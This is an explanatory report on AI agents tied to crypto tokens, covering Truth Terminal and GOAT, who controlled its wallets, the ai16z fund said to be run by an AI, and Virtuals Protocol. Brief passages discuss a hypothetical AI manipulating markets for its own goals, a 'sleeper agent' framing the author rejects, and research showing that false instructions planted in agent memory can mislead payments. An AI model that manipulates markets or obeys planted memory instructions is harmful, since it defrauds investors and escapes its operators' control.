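People concerned about AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a limited incident that reveals a danger before it becomes serious. The LessWrong reconstruction presents GOAT as one. It says an AI attracted attention, used that attention to pursue its goals and drove up the price of certain coins, without anyone having planned this. It then describes a hypothetical, more capable system that runs a popular account, controls an investment fund and moves prices to suit its own trades. Marino and Juels give a milder account, in which the agent received a wallet containing GOAT and "via promotion" increased its value to over $1 million.

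The Russell episode supports part of this argument, since a few words written by a language model multiplied the coin's price within minutes. But in the GOAT affair, the bot lacked most of what makes the imagined system dangerous. It could not trade, and it announced Goatseus Maximus before the token existed. With Russell, the people who spammed the bot appear to have done the planning, and traders took the profit. The price jump is also weak evidence about larger markets. A coin worth under $2 million may trade in a pool so small that a few thousand dollars shifts the price, while the same burst of buying would hardly move a large company's shares. The episode does show that people can use a bot with a large audience to manipulate a thin market, because they can write to it and it repeats what they write.

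The reconstruction's "sleeper agent" label does not strengthen the warning, because Ayrey built no hidden trigger into the model, and the model had talked openly about goatse for three months before it endorsed a goatse coin. Even according to the reconstruction, the mechanism is unclear.

Newman took nearly the opposite view and headed part of his article "This Is A Story About Crypto, Not AI". He argued that people found the bot funny and gave it money as a lark, which shows a lot about crypto culture and very little about AI. He accepted that AIs would probably make money on the internet one day, but thought stories like this one were more distracting than enlightening as a preview of that.

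The gifts and the speculation fit his account, but a spelling mistake a few days later suggests that the AI also mattered to GOAT's price. On 20 October, Truth Terminal posted the word "grouops". Some holders took this as proof that a human was writing the posts, and The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported that GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21. Ayrey explained that language models imitate the text they read, and that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter. Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'*, reports that the price recovered to $0.33 after that explanation.

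Memecoins often lose half their value for no reason, so the fall and recovery don't prove what traders valued. Still, the traders gave their reason at the time, and the price recovered when they heard an answer to it. Apparently they were paying partly because they believed no human wrote the posts. Newman can reply that a belief about AI is still a fact about the people who hold it, and he would be right that the bot didn't need impressive abilities to inspire this belief.

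In a third reading, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and the religious studies scholar Beth Singler call GOAT "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition" in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). The term comes from a group of philosophers and artists at Warwick University in the 1990s. Unlike an ordinary superstition, which is just false, a hyperstition is a fiction that comes true because it changes what people do as it circulates. The philosopher Nick Land, whom Shanahan and Singler quote, thought markets especially prone to this because confidence affects prices.

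Hyperstition, the feedback between a story and its believers, describes GOAT's first hour well. The bot wrote that it would bring Goatseus Maximus into existence by writing about it, and a reader then spent $2 on Pump.fun to create the token. After that, each buyer who believed the story raised the price, which gave the next buyer a reason to believe it. But hyperstition doesn't explain why this story worked and others didn't. The bot had also announced its own token, $TRUTH, but The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) notes that it ended up endorsing GOAT instead. Traders launched thousands of coins as tributes to the bot, and most failed. The person who created GOAT also had an ordinary motive, the chance of making a lot of money.

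### Separating the bot from Andreessen and the traders

All three readings depend on how much of GOAT's price the bot caused, which the timing of its endorsement can't establish. GOAT had already risen about 450-fold, from $4,000 to $1.8 million, before the endorsement, but those early buyers may have been betting that the bot would endorse a coin named after its own joke. If so, the bot influenced the price before it posted about the token.

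Comparing coins is more informative. All 300 tokens in the wallet shared the bot's fame and its connection to Andreessen, yet most were worthless, and GOAT was the only one the bot had promoted by 16 October. That suggests the mention mattered. But GOAT's popularity could also have led to the mention, because a coin's enthusiastic holders send the bot more messages, which makes it more likely to mention the coin. A proper test would choose coins at random, have the bot mention half of them and compare the prices, but this would come very close to market manipulation.

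The nearest benchmark is a study of human crypto influencers that the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University summarised. Coins gained an average of 1.83% in the day after an influencer's tweet but lost an average of 6.53% over 30 days. Russell's 600% rise and quick reversal follow the same pattern. The rise was far larger, but it made the news because it was extreme, and tiny coins jump more easily.

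Andreessen's fame was probably necessary at the start. Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* reports that the bot had only a few dozen followers when he found it. By late October it had over 160,000. Traders also advertised GOAT as the first token with venture capital backing and an AI's endorsement, although it had no venture capital backing. But the grant had been public for three months before GOAT took off, and the price kept climbing after he denied any involvement. The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches* suggests that his later podcast remarks prompted a new high of $725 million. Within two days of that podcast, however, the exchange Binance began offering futures on GOAT with up to 75 times leverage, which is another plausible cause of the rise.

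Coordination among traders is harder to see. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) examined 34,988 memecoins on four blockchains and found extensive use of artificial growth tactics in 82.6% of those that had returned more than 100%. These tactics include wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a coin look popular. Given that base rate, some manipulation of GOAT is more likely than not.

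In GOAT's favour, Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* found that the ten largest holders owned only about 10.1% of the supply. This is limited evidence, because one person can spread tokens over many addresses, and a group that bought in the first hour could have sold most of its tokens before anyone counted. The blockchain records every purchase from that hour, so a researcher could check whether the early buyers' wallets were funded from a common source, whether they bought within seconds of each other and whether any belonged to people who were tagging the bot that night.

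## Who controlled Truth Terminal's wallets

In October 2024, Andy Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's money in nearly every way. He kept the wallet, approved the posts that moved GOAT's price, ran the software and could switch it off. Over the next few months he assembled a council and announced a foundation, both intended to take over some of that control. How much they took over is hard to establish because most of the evidence comes from Ayrey's own posts and news summaries of those posts.

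### Ayrey's statement of October 2024

Ayrey explained the arrangements in a post that IQ.wiki, an online crypto encyclopedia, dates to 21 October, the day after the "grouops" typo caused GOAT's price to fall sharply. He wrote that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, such as a trust, designed to meet the bot's needs. He said he would not change the wallet's holdings until a transparent governance process was in place.

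ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* gives a fuller version of the post, in which Ayrey also disclosed his own stake. He held 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him, and had passed some on to friends and AI researchers. He had made no trades since the hype began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for trading to be fair. He promised not to sell any GOAT until he had published a roadmap and a research paper, though he hoped to benefit from the token.

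IQ.wiki valued the bot's 1.93 million GOAT at just over $832,000, or about $0.43 each. At that price Ayrey's holding was worth about $540,000, and at the November peak it would have been worth $1.7 million. Ayrey, who approved the bot's posts about GOAT, therefore owned almost two-thirds as much of it as the bot did. He could read each post before anyone else and knew when it would go out, and only his promise kept him from trading on this knowledge. The ledger would show a sale from any address known to be his, but he could have used others. There is no evidence that he did, and he volunteered the disclosure.

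Ayrey also wrote in the post that the bot produced all its tweets itself and that he had not put information into its prompts. This is harder to accept, because he had asked it about GOAT directly on the night of the launch. He later told Walker that he had asked several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin, and had read all the possible answers before approving the tweet. It was reasonable to check that the model was sure, but by naming the coin in his question he put it into the prompt. That October, Protos reported that Ayrey had admitted the bot was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion, which fits the facts better.

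### The hijacking of Ayrey's account

On 29 October, when GOAT was 19 days old, Ayrey's chief technology officer and his head of security woke him on holiday in Thailand because hackers had taken over his personal X account. The hackers were using it to advertise their own memecoin, but had not got into the bot's X account or its wallets.

Ayrey told Walker that the attacker had used fake documents to impersonate him to the company managing his website's domain. Whoever controls a domain can redirect its email, including password-reset messages, so the attacker probably got into the X account this way. Ayrey needed three days to get the account back.

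The hackers named their token after Infinite Backrooms and made about $600,000 before its price collapsed. *Truth Terminal*, a profile of the bot on the website Solana Compass, attributes that figure to The Block. The hackers didn't need the bot's keys, because buyers judged whether a token was genuine largely by who announced it, and a post from an account they trusted was enough. The $600,000 was nearly half the value of the bot's own GOAT, which was worth about $1.35 million on paper at the price of roughly $0.70 from four days earlier.

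Some people suspected Ayrey of staging the hack to sell a token himself. Walker reports that a respected independent blockchain investigator supported Ayrey's story and tied the attack to a larger hacking operation. Ayrey later told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who was losing the proceeds in online casinos.

Afterwards, Ayrey's team moved the bot's funds to new wallets as a precaution, although nobody had broken into the old ones. The key to an ordinary crypto address can't be changed, so if someone may have copied it, the owner has to move the funds to a new address.

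Moves like this also make traders nervous because the owner may be getting ready to sell. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) mentions that one migration of the bot's treasury worried market watchers even though GOAT's price was rising.

### The council

By December 2024, Ayrey was apparently sharing control of the money. According to the Solana Compass profile, TechCrunch reported that month that the funds could move only after Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council had signed off. Taken at face value, this rule let either Ayrey or the other members block a transfer and gave the bot no vote.

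It is unclear who the other council members were. CoinGape, summarising a January 2025 post by Ayrey, describes them as "highly ethical humans" who would serve as the bot's "agents, advocates, and training data", but names none of them. "Training data" presumably means that the model would learn from conversations with them. Pirate Wires describes something similar at Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, where the bot talks in a forum with people versed in AI consciousness research, child development and dream analysis. Ayrey also hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma, partly because of things he had not let the bot tweet. Some of these people may have sat on the council, but their expertise relates to the bot's development rather than to safeguarding funds.

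A separate group may have handled the money. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) refers to a "financial committee" that discussed the wallet with Ayrey in early January. It does not name the members or explain how the committee related to the council.

It is also uncertain whether the council could technically block a transfer or had to trust Ayrey to follow its decisions. A multisignature wallet would have prevented him from moving the money alone, but if the council relied on a promise, he could have ignored its members and signed the transfer himself. Neither CoinGape nor the Solana Compass profile mentions a multisignature wallet or a required number of signatures. The profile concludes that "a small council holds the wallet", which suggests shared keys, but it is a later summary of press reports.

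Anyone who knows the treasury's current address could partly settle this by checking the ledger, where a smart contract that requires several signatures records them. Finding none would not prove that Ayrey acted alone, because some custody services divide a single key into shares for several people, and a transfer they approve together looks like one made by a single person. Finding several signatures would not prove that several people agreed, since one person can hold enough keys to meet the requirement, such as two keys under a two-out-of-three rule.

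### The private sale of Fartcoin

The first big decision under the new arrangements came in January 2025, when Fartcoin was near its highest price. Early that month, Ayrey and the financial committee discussed how to manage the bot's holdings without disturbing the markets for them. An anonymous buyer then offered to buy Fartcoin over the counter, meaning in a private deal at an agreed price instead of through an exchange or liquidity pool. The sale went through around midday GMT on 21 January.

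News headlines disagreed about who sold the Fartcoin. CoinGape's headline and Vasileva's, *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, identified Truth Terminal as the seller. Jakobson's, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, attributed the sale to Ayrey, which is more accurate. In ChainCatcher's account, Ayrey and the committee discussed the holdings and accepted the offer, and the model had no part in either.

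According to Vasileva, the deal covered 15 million Fartcoin and left the bot with tokens worth $7.41 million at $1.45 each, which works out to about 5.1 million tokens. The article prints "5.1B", but that many tokens would have been worth $7.4 billion, and *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026) gives the total supply as one billion. The bot therefore owned about 20 million Fartcoin before the deal, or 2% of the supply, and Ayrey sold roughly three-quarters of them.

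None of these articles gives the sale price. At $1.45 each, the 15 million tokens would have brought in $21.75 million, but a buyer of so many at once, with conditions attached, would normally expect a discount. The price may not appear on the ledger either, since the buyer could have paid from an unrelated address or through a bank.

The main condition, which Jakobson quotes from Ayrey, was that the tokens be "held responsibly". ChainCatcher says this barred the buyer from selling in a way that would affect the market price, while Vasileva says it required the buyer to hold the tokens for the long term. Other Fartcoin holders had an interest in the condition but could hardly enforce it against a buyer they couldn't identify. A smart contract could have locked the tokens until a set date, but none of these three sources mentions one. Although the sale was private, the price still fell. On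 23 January, CoinGape reported that Fartcoin had dropped by more than 16% in 24 hours, though the wider crypto market was falling too.

Ayrey only partly kept his October promise to leave the wallet's holdings alone until a transparent governance process existed. A process existed by January, and he announced the sale within about two days. But according to summaries by CoinGape and ChainCatcher, the announcement left out the buyer's identity, the price and the names of the people who had approved the deal.

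Part of the proceeds went into GOAT, which Ayrey planned to hold for the long term on the bot's behalf. Vasileva puts the bot's GOAT at around 0.5% of the supply, or 5 million tokens, about 3.07 million more than it had in October. CoinGape reports that a large trader had just swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Vasileva notes that many traders believed someone connected to Truth Terminal had made this swap. The matching amounts support that belief but don't prove it, because 0.5% is a rounded figure and the trader paid in Fartcoin, whereas Ayrey described spending the proceeds of the private sale. If the traders were right, the GOAT purchase used only a small part of the value of the bot's Fartcoin.

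Ayrey announced at the same time that a new foundation for the bot had enough capital to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as graphics processors. Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, told Walker that Truth Terminal suggests people will soon use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money". Donors sent the tokens voluntarily, and Walker adds that Munger's point doesn't mean Ayrey did anything illegal.

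Tax was another concern. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without giving Ayrey an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. For example, if a tax authority treated a gift of tokens worth $25 million on paper as Ayrey's income and taxed it at 35%, he would owe $8.75 million. If the tokens then sold for only a tenth of their paper value, they would raise just $2.5 million towards the bill. Vasileva gives this as a reason for the legal structure, not for the Fartcoin sale, although selling a token with real buyers would also have raised cash for any tax due.

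### What was in the $43 million portfolio

After the sale, Vasileva valued the bot's portfolio at $43 million, spread over more than 500 tokens. The table breaks this down, using CoinGape's price of $0.3158 for GOAT. The last row is the remainder.

| Holding | Number of tokens | Paper value | Share of portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BORI | 90,000 | Over $25 million | 58% |
| Fartcoin | 5.1 million | $7.4 million | 17% |
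| GOAT | About 5 million | $1.6 million | 4% |
| About 500 other tokens | Various | Up to $9 million | 21% |

More than half of the bot's wealth was in BORI, a donated token that few people have heard of. The valuation implies a price of about $280 per token. Vasileva does not report how many could have been sold at that price, but warns that selling the donated tokens would essentially have killed the projects behind them. SCOOP, the bot's largest holding for a time in October, lost more than a third of its paper value within a day.

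Fartcoin and GOAT, which had active markets, made up only $9 million of the portfolio. If BORI and the 500 smaller tokens had sold for a tenth of their quoted value, the whole portfolio would have brought in about $12 million, less than a third of the headline figure.

The portfolio had been worth more before the sale. At the peak Fartcoin price Rabbit gives, $2.48, 20 million tokens alone would have been worth about $50 million. Both peaks in Walker's article, about $50 million and more than $66 million, are therefore believable as paper values. They were also less far-fetched than the BORI valuation, because Ayrey found a buyer for most of the Fartcoin.

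He sold at a good time, because by 2026 Fartcoin had fallen 92% from its peak, to about $0.20, according to Rabbit. At that price, the 15 million tokens he sold would be worth $3 million and the 5.1 million he kept about $1 million. GOAT fell even further. At its market capitalisation of $14.1 million, 0.5% of the supply is worth about $70,000.

Ayrey's own 1.25 million GOAT, if he still has them, would be worth less than $18,000. In the January post he promised to donate his GOAT to the bot when it became practical, but gave no date. GOAT's price rose 16% in a day, and CoinGape thought the promise had contributed.

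### The foundation

In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation, the legal entity he had promised in October. Pandey reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that, after a review, Ayrey found that he was legally responsible for the bot's wallet, intellectual property and overall management. The foundation was to take over these responsibilities.

Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution and compared it to guardianship or conservatorship, in which someone manages the affairs of a person who cannot manage them alone. According to Pirate Wires, the foundation lets the AI enter into legal contracts with the help of human custodians. In practice, a person has to read and sign the contract, and the model can at most produce text in favour of it. The foundation, which Walker calls the Truth Collective, is also meant to own the bot's intellectual property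 and related digital assets. Whether an entity can own things on behalf of an AI is a legal question, separate from the practical question of who runs the entity.

Walker, Pirate Wires and CoinGape broadly agree on the foundation's purpose, but none gives its precise legal form, the country where Ayrey registered it or the names of the custodians. A foundation's charter would normally set out who appoints and removes the people in charge, how they vote, and who gets the assets if it closes. A press summary would look the same whether Ayrey can replace the custodians at will, and so still controls the money indirectly, or has given up control because they can overrule him and he cannot dismiss them.

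Even the foundation's existence is a little uncertain. In January 2025, Ayrey described it as established, but nine months later Walker wrote that the Truth Collective "will be" a non-profit. The later Solana Compass profile, which cites Walker's article, notes that the project's official wiki still lists the "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood for the bot as a long-term goal. The wiki may be out of date. Or Ayrey may have registered an entity but not finished transferring the wallets and other assets to it, in which case he would presumably still be responsible for whatever he had not transferred.

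The Solana Compass profile reports that Ayrey runs the bot through a lab called Upward Spiral, and Walker reports that two venture capital firms and an independent investor fund the lab. So the foundation is supposed to own the bot's assets while a separate organisation operates the bot, and Ayrey has a leading role in both. The foundation can give grants, and the lab would be an obvious recipient because it is already training the bot. None of the reports mentions such a grant, but if one were proposed, it would matter a great deal whether Ayrey could vote on it.

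The bot's own wishes are an awkward guide for the custodians. Ayrey says that the ultimate goal is for the bot to "own itself", and ChainCatcher says that the foundation's tasks include helping it achieve its current objectives. But Pirate Wires reports that the bot repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. Accepting would hand the treasury to the man who trained the model and chose which of its outputs the public saw. The custodians should clearly refuse, as a guardian should, but they would then be overruling the supposed owner, so the bot's stated wishes do not decide where the money goes. Those wishes are also unstable. Ayrey told Walker that the bot has claimed to be a forest, a god and, sometimes, Ayrey himself.

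### Andreessen's retelling

In 2026, Marc Andreessen retold the story of his grant and this time said the bot had made a payment on its own. The purchase he has described is the image-generation tool that Ayrey agreed to build for $1,000.

This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from 2024. About two weeks after GOAT's launch, Blockworks wrote that the "key unlock" would come if and when the bot could sign transactions, so it evidently could not do so yet. Blockworks was an outside observer, but Ayrey had just said that he managed the wallet himself. Two months later, according to TechCrunch, transfers needed the approval of several people. The later Solana Compass profile still describes the bot as holding no keys of its own.

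Andreessen's version could be literally true if Ayrey gave the bot a separate wallet with a small allowance. That would not have been difficult or, with $1,000 at stake, very risky. A transaction on the ledger with the right date and amount would support the story, but only the records of the server running the bot could show whether the software or Ayrey had signed it. More probably, the model wrote that it agreed to the price, and Ayrey moved the $1,000 from the wallet he managed to one of his own.

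## ai16z, a fund presented as run by an AI

People who bought into ai16z paid for a share in a fund that an AI was going to manage, whereas Truth Terminal's money came from gifts with no promised return. The programmer Shaw Walters launched the fund on 24 October 2024, two weeks after GOAT appeared. Its manager was a persona called Marc AIndreessen, or AI Marc, a parody of Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who had sent Truth Terminal its bitcoin. Neither Andreessen nor his firm, a16z, was involved. The launch statement, signed by the persona, promised "a high degree of autonomy" even in the early stages (ai16z, 2024).

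Andreessen noticed within days and posted a screenshot of the persona's profile with the words "GAUNTLET THROWN". The fund held about $1 million. According to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), the market capitalisation of its token briefly reached $96.6 million and then fell by almost half.

### How the fund raised money

The platform daos.fun, then four weeks old, let selected traders raise money for small funds. Each fund was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token holders in principle own a common treasury and vote on how to use it. According to ai16z's *FAQ and Support*, a creator had one week to raise a set amount of SOL, and all contributors paid the same price per token. If the creator missed the target, contributors could take their SOL back. Otherwise, the creator took charge of the SOL, and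 the token began trading at a price set by a formula.

ai16z raised little money. In the project's recap of its first week, an investor called Elijah recalled spending 80 SOL and finding he owned 17% of the tokens. If everyone paid the same price, the whole supply cost about 470 SOL, or roughly $80,000 at the time. Elijah soon gave most of his tokens away, including 11% of the supply to a fund for developers, which the project kept in a multisignature wallet.

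Most of the treasury was donated tokens. Its main holding was DegenAI, a token attached to another of Walters' AI personas, and the makers of an unofficial AI Marc coin sent 4.2% of their supply. The fund also spent its fees on DegenAI. The recap lists a fee of 8% of profits, and ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), the notes of a public question session, adds a 1% management fee. These purchases of its founder's other token tended to raise the paper value of the DegenAI the fund already held.

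Holders could sell the token while its market value was above the amount originally raised. Otherwise they had to wait until 24 October 2025, when the fund was due to expire. The platform would then freeze the wallet, and holders could destroy their tokens for a proportional share of its contents. SolanaFloor's *From Memecoins to Meme Hedge Funds* describes an equal split of SOL profits between creator and investors, which does not match the 8% in the project's recap. Holders were also meant to vote on matters such as issuing more tokens, but daos.fun had not yet released its voting software at launch.

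### Scoring tips for trust

AI Marc was going to take investment tips from token holders on the chat service Discord and rate how far to trust each of them. A member would post a token's address and a level of confidence. The software would then calculate how much the fund would have gained or lost by following the tip, and adjust the member's trust score. A failed tip would lower the score much more if the member had given it with high confidence.

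elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, the project's page on the persona, describes scores between 0 and 1, based at first on simulated trades alone. The inputs appear in ai16z's *Trust Engine System*: the share of tips that succeeded, the average performance of the recommended tokens, and measures of risk and consistency. The software also applied penalties for bad recommendations:

| What happened to the recommended token | Penalty |
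|---|---|
| Its creators abandoned it and took the money (a "rug pull") | −1.0 |
| It was a scam | −0.8 |
| Holders sold it off rapidly | −0.4 |
| Its trading looked suspicious | −0.2 |

The documentation gives no formula for combining these factors into one score. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the underlying software, shows how a score could affect a trade. Before swapping one token for another, the program looks up the trust score and refuses the swap if the score is below a minimum. A separate function suggests how much to buy at low, medium and high conviction.

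Influence also depended on how many ai16z tokens a member held. The launch statement called this a safeguard against manipulation, but it also let people buy influence. SolanaFloor pointed out that traders could buy ai16z tokens just to persuade AI Marc to invest the treasury in coins they already owned.

People could have manipulated the scores even without that rule. Suppose someone opens 64 accounts and gives six tips from each, and every tip has an even chance of success. On average, one account will get all six right by luck, and the owner can then use it to recommend a coin they want to sell. The project's page on AI Marc lists gaming and collusion among the risks and proposes moderation and anomaly detection. The software could also record members' internet addresses and social media accounts, but this would catch only careless cheats.

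### Who traded the treasury

In October 2024 Walters' team described three phases: software testing, paper trading, and trading real assets. A later goal was to generate the private key inside a trusted execution environment so the developers could not use it.

| Stage | Who could sign real trades | Evidence that the project reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Walters, as the fund's creator | Agents ran on test servers in October 2024 |
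| Paper trading | Still Walters, since simulated trades need no signature | The project documented the design |
| Live trading by software | The software and anyone else with access to the wallet | Signs of automatic selling by fixed rules |
| Key sealed from the developers | Only the sealed software | None |

The project's publicity overstated its progress through these stages. *FAQ and Support* calls ai16z "fully managed by autonomous investors", but says further down that the first testing phase is still in progress. elizaOS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, by contrast, says that humans would influence the agents' buying and selling "for now". In December, Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind 'ai16z' AI agent project* still described the fund's assets as "set to be traded" by the bot.

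By January 2025 the software had a function for making swaps on behalf of the DAO, which Gao and colleagues list in their paper, but this doesn't show that anyone connected it to the treasury. They also wrote that fully autonomous planning was some years away. Yet the website at the time, elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, said that AI agents were using the fund's assets to carry out "precise trade strategies".

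The best evidence of automatic trading is an undated "liquidation phase" described on the AI Marc page. If less than $500,000 of a token changed hands in a day, the fund sold it in random lots of up to $500, at least five hours apart. If the volume was higher, each sale was 20–40% the size of an incoming purchase. The fund put 70% of the profits into its own token. It had bought more than 200,000 of these tokens, worth at most about $500,000 at their highest price.

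A program probably made at least some of these sales, since a person could hardly respond to every incoming purchase by hand. But a program can follow such rules without a language model, a trust score or any assessment of a coin. People had evidently chosen the rules, and the page does not show who held the key.

A person made the best-documented decision about the treasury. Other crypto projects had been donating their tokens to ai16z, and in late January 2025 Walters sold some of those tokens, which angered the donors. According to a digest of the project's Discord server by elizaOS (2025), he called the sales emergency measures to protect the ai16z token and pay for development. The project was spending $3–4 million a year, according to elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) of 31 January. Members responded to the sales by proposing clearer treasury rules and a legal entity in Wyoming. The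 Discord digest does not mention AI Marc having any say in the sales.

A second dispute arose in June 2025, when holders complained that about 40 million DegenAI tokens had moved from the treasury to a personal wallet, followed by selling that took the price to a new low. The team said it had sold tokens to add to liquidity pools and would replace them from the fund's assets, according to elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) of 25 June. In the Discord digest that elizaOS (2025) published for 22 June, one participant objected that nobody had confirmed the wallet was the DAO's, and another replied that the wallet had dealt with the DAO before. The blockchain does not show who owned the wallet or, as Yu and colleagues found with other projects, whether a program signed the transfer.

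This evidence doesn't show that AI Marc ever traded the treasury on its own judgement, though simple software probably sold some of it. Giving AI Marc control of the treasury would also have been risky, because Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that false instructions stored in the memory of agents built on the project's software could mislead them about payments.

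### The token's price and the fund's assets

The token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025, with a market capitalisation of more than $2.6 billion, according to the later class action as summarised in ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. The project claimed assets of "$25m+" on its website when it changed its name at the end of January.

| Date | Token's market capitalisation | Fund's assets | Ratio |
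|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, at the first high | $96.6 million | About $1 million | 97 |
| Later in October 2024 | $47 million | About $800,000 | 59 |
| January 2025, at the peak | $2.6 billion | $25 million or more | Up to 104 |

The second row comes from ChainCatcher's *Analyzing daos.fun*. The ratio in the last row is uncertain because the two figures are a few weeks apart, and prices of AI tokens fell sharply in between. If the treasury had already lost three-quarters of its value when the website listed it at $25 million, it would have been worth $100 million at the peak, and the ratio would be 26. The $25 million was also only a paper value, and the data were unreliable. In October, daos.fun showed the fund holding $232 billion of a rival token whose entire supply was worth $106,000.

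Even so, the assets account for very little of the price. Spread over 1.1 billion tokens, $25 million comes to 2.3 cents each. Someone who paid $2.47 and waited for the fund to expire could expect to redeem about 1% of that, unless the treasury grew enormously.

Many buyers of the ai16z token wanted a stake in ElizaOS, then called Eliza, the software that ran AI Marc. Its developers had created the fund to support their work on AI agents, but the software became far more popular than the fund. By mid-January, more than 350 people had contributed code and developers had copied it over 3,100 times, according to OAK Research's *A closer look at Ai16z (AI16Z)* (2025). OAK Research called the token the only way to gain exposure to this success, but noted that it had no use beyond governance. Anyone could use the software for free, and the token gave no right to income from it. Buyers were betting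 on proposals, such as a launch platform on which people would need ai16z tokens to buy newly listed agents.

Buyers could also get "partner" status with 100,000 tokens, which would have cost $247,000 at the peak. Partners had their own Discord channel and could hope for free tokens from other projects, but for most people this can't have been worth the price. Others were backing Walters himself. Elijah had lost money on DegenAI and suspected a scam because the persona's posts seemed too human. An hour-long video call with Walters won him over, and he bought ai16z without hesitation when it launched.

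The remaining reason was the hope of selling at a higher price, which worked very well for some people. By 11 January the most successful trader had realised $39 million in profit, more than the fund's claimed assets. Such profits came from later buyers, not from anything the fund had earned. By that date the token had fallen 39% from its peak, and by March it was down 92%.

### ElizaOS, the new token and the lawsuit

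On 28 January 2025, Chris Dixon of a16z's crypto division said on a podcast that the firm had demanded a name change because ai16z was causing "a little bit of confusion". Walters renamed the project ElizaOS. According to the website, neither the assets nor the governance would change. By August the token's total value was about $100 million, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X*.

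In October and November 2025, around the time the fund was due to expire, the project exchanged the old token for a new one and increased the supply tenfold, from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Holders needed ten new tokens for each old one to keep their share, but they received six, because only 60% of the new supply went to them. Someone with 1% of the old supply therefore ended up with 0.6% of the new.

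According to the class action, 15% went to undisclosed private investors, 10% to the team and other contributors, and the remaining 15% to entities the defendants controlled. The plaintiff alleged that the project had not disclosed this dilution in advance. The project presented the new token as a currency for AI agents. Value The Markets' *Eliza Labs Transitions to $elizaOS* stated that the project's agents were "managing real capital today", including one that rebalanced its portfolio autonomously. That claim concerned later products, so it is not evidence that AI Marc ran the original fund.

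Gorka Pikabea, an investor living in Spain, filed the class action in a New York federal court on 20 April 2026. He sued Walters, Walters' company Eliza Labs, another individual and the DAO on behalf of everyone who had bought the tokens since launch. He identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses. He mainly alleged that the defendants had advertised an autonomous AI fund while Walters and other insiders controlled it. In the complaint, he cited a Protos report, published in the fund's first week, that humans were operating the agent.

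The defendants could cite the published phases and the words "for now", from which careful readers could tell that the AI was not yet trading. Against this, the plaintiff could cite the phrase "fully managed by autonomous investors" and the website, which described AI trading as already under way although the project had not shown that it was.

No court decided between them, because Walters settled. In August 2026 he announced that the project had given a group of holders its remaining treasury and available funds, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. The project evidently still had a treasury more than nine months after holders were supposed to receive its contents.

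Walters declared the token dead and said the foundation behind it was closing. Since he owns the intellectual property, he plans to keep developing the software, without a token. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's total value at about $305,000, down more than 99.9% from its peak.

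## Luna and aixbt, agents launched with their own tokens

Shaw Walters' team wrote its own software for ai16z and raised the money on a separate platform. Virtuals Protocol offered both the software and the fundraising in one place. From October 2024, anyone could use it to create an AI agent in a few steps, along with a token named after the agent. Buyers of the token were supposed to become co-owners of the agent, and a fee on their trades was supposed to pay for running it.

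Two of the platform's best-known agents were Luna, a virtual pop singer that paid people from a wallet, and aixbt, which commented on crypto markets and lost about 55 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in March 2025.

### An agent and a token in one purchase

Creating an agent cost 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, or about $150 at the price used in a guide by Pear by Virtuals. Virtuals then issued one billion of the agent's tokens and sold them at a price that rose with every purchase, as on Pump.fun. According to the guide, the first 2,000 VIRTUAL bought 24.8% of the supply, and 42,000 VIRTUAL bought 87.4%. These figures fit a formula that assumes an imaginary starting reserve of 6,000 VIRTUAL and a 1% fee. Under that formula, the market capitalisation rose about 63-fold, from 6,000 to 377,000 VIRTUAL, by the time buyers had paid in 42,000.

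At that point the token graduated to an ordinary liquidity pool. The creator could make the first purchase, so a creator who spent 2,000 VIRTUAL at launch would own tokens worth about 93,000 VIRTUAL on paper at graduation, more than twice the total VIRTUAL that buyers had paid in.

Forkast reports that the 42,000 VIRTUAL went into a liquidity pool that the platform locked for ten years, so it let people trade the token but could not pay for servers. Alea Research's *Spotlight* nevertheless explains the threshold as a way to make sure that agents have enough money to run their models and store their data.

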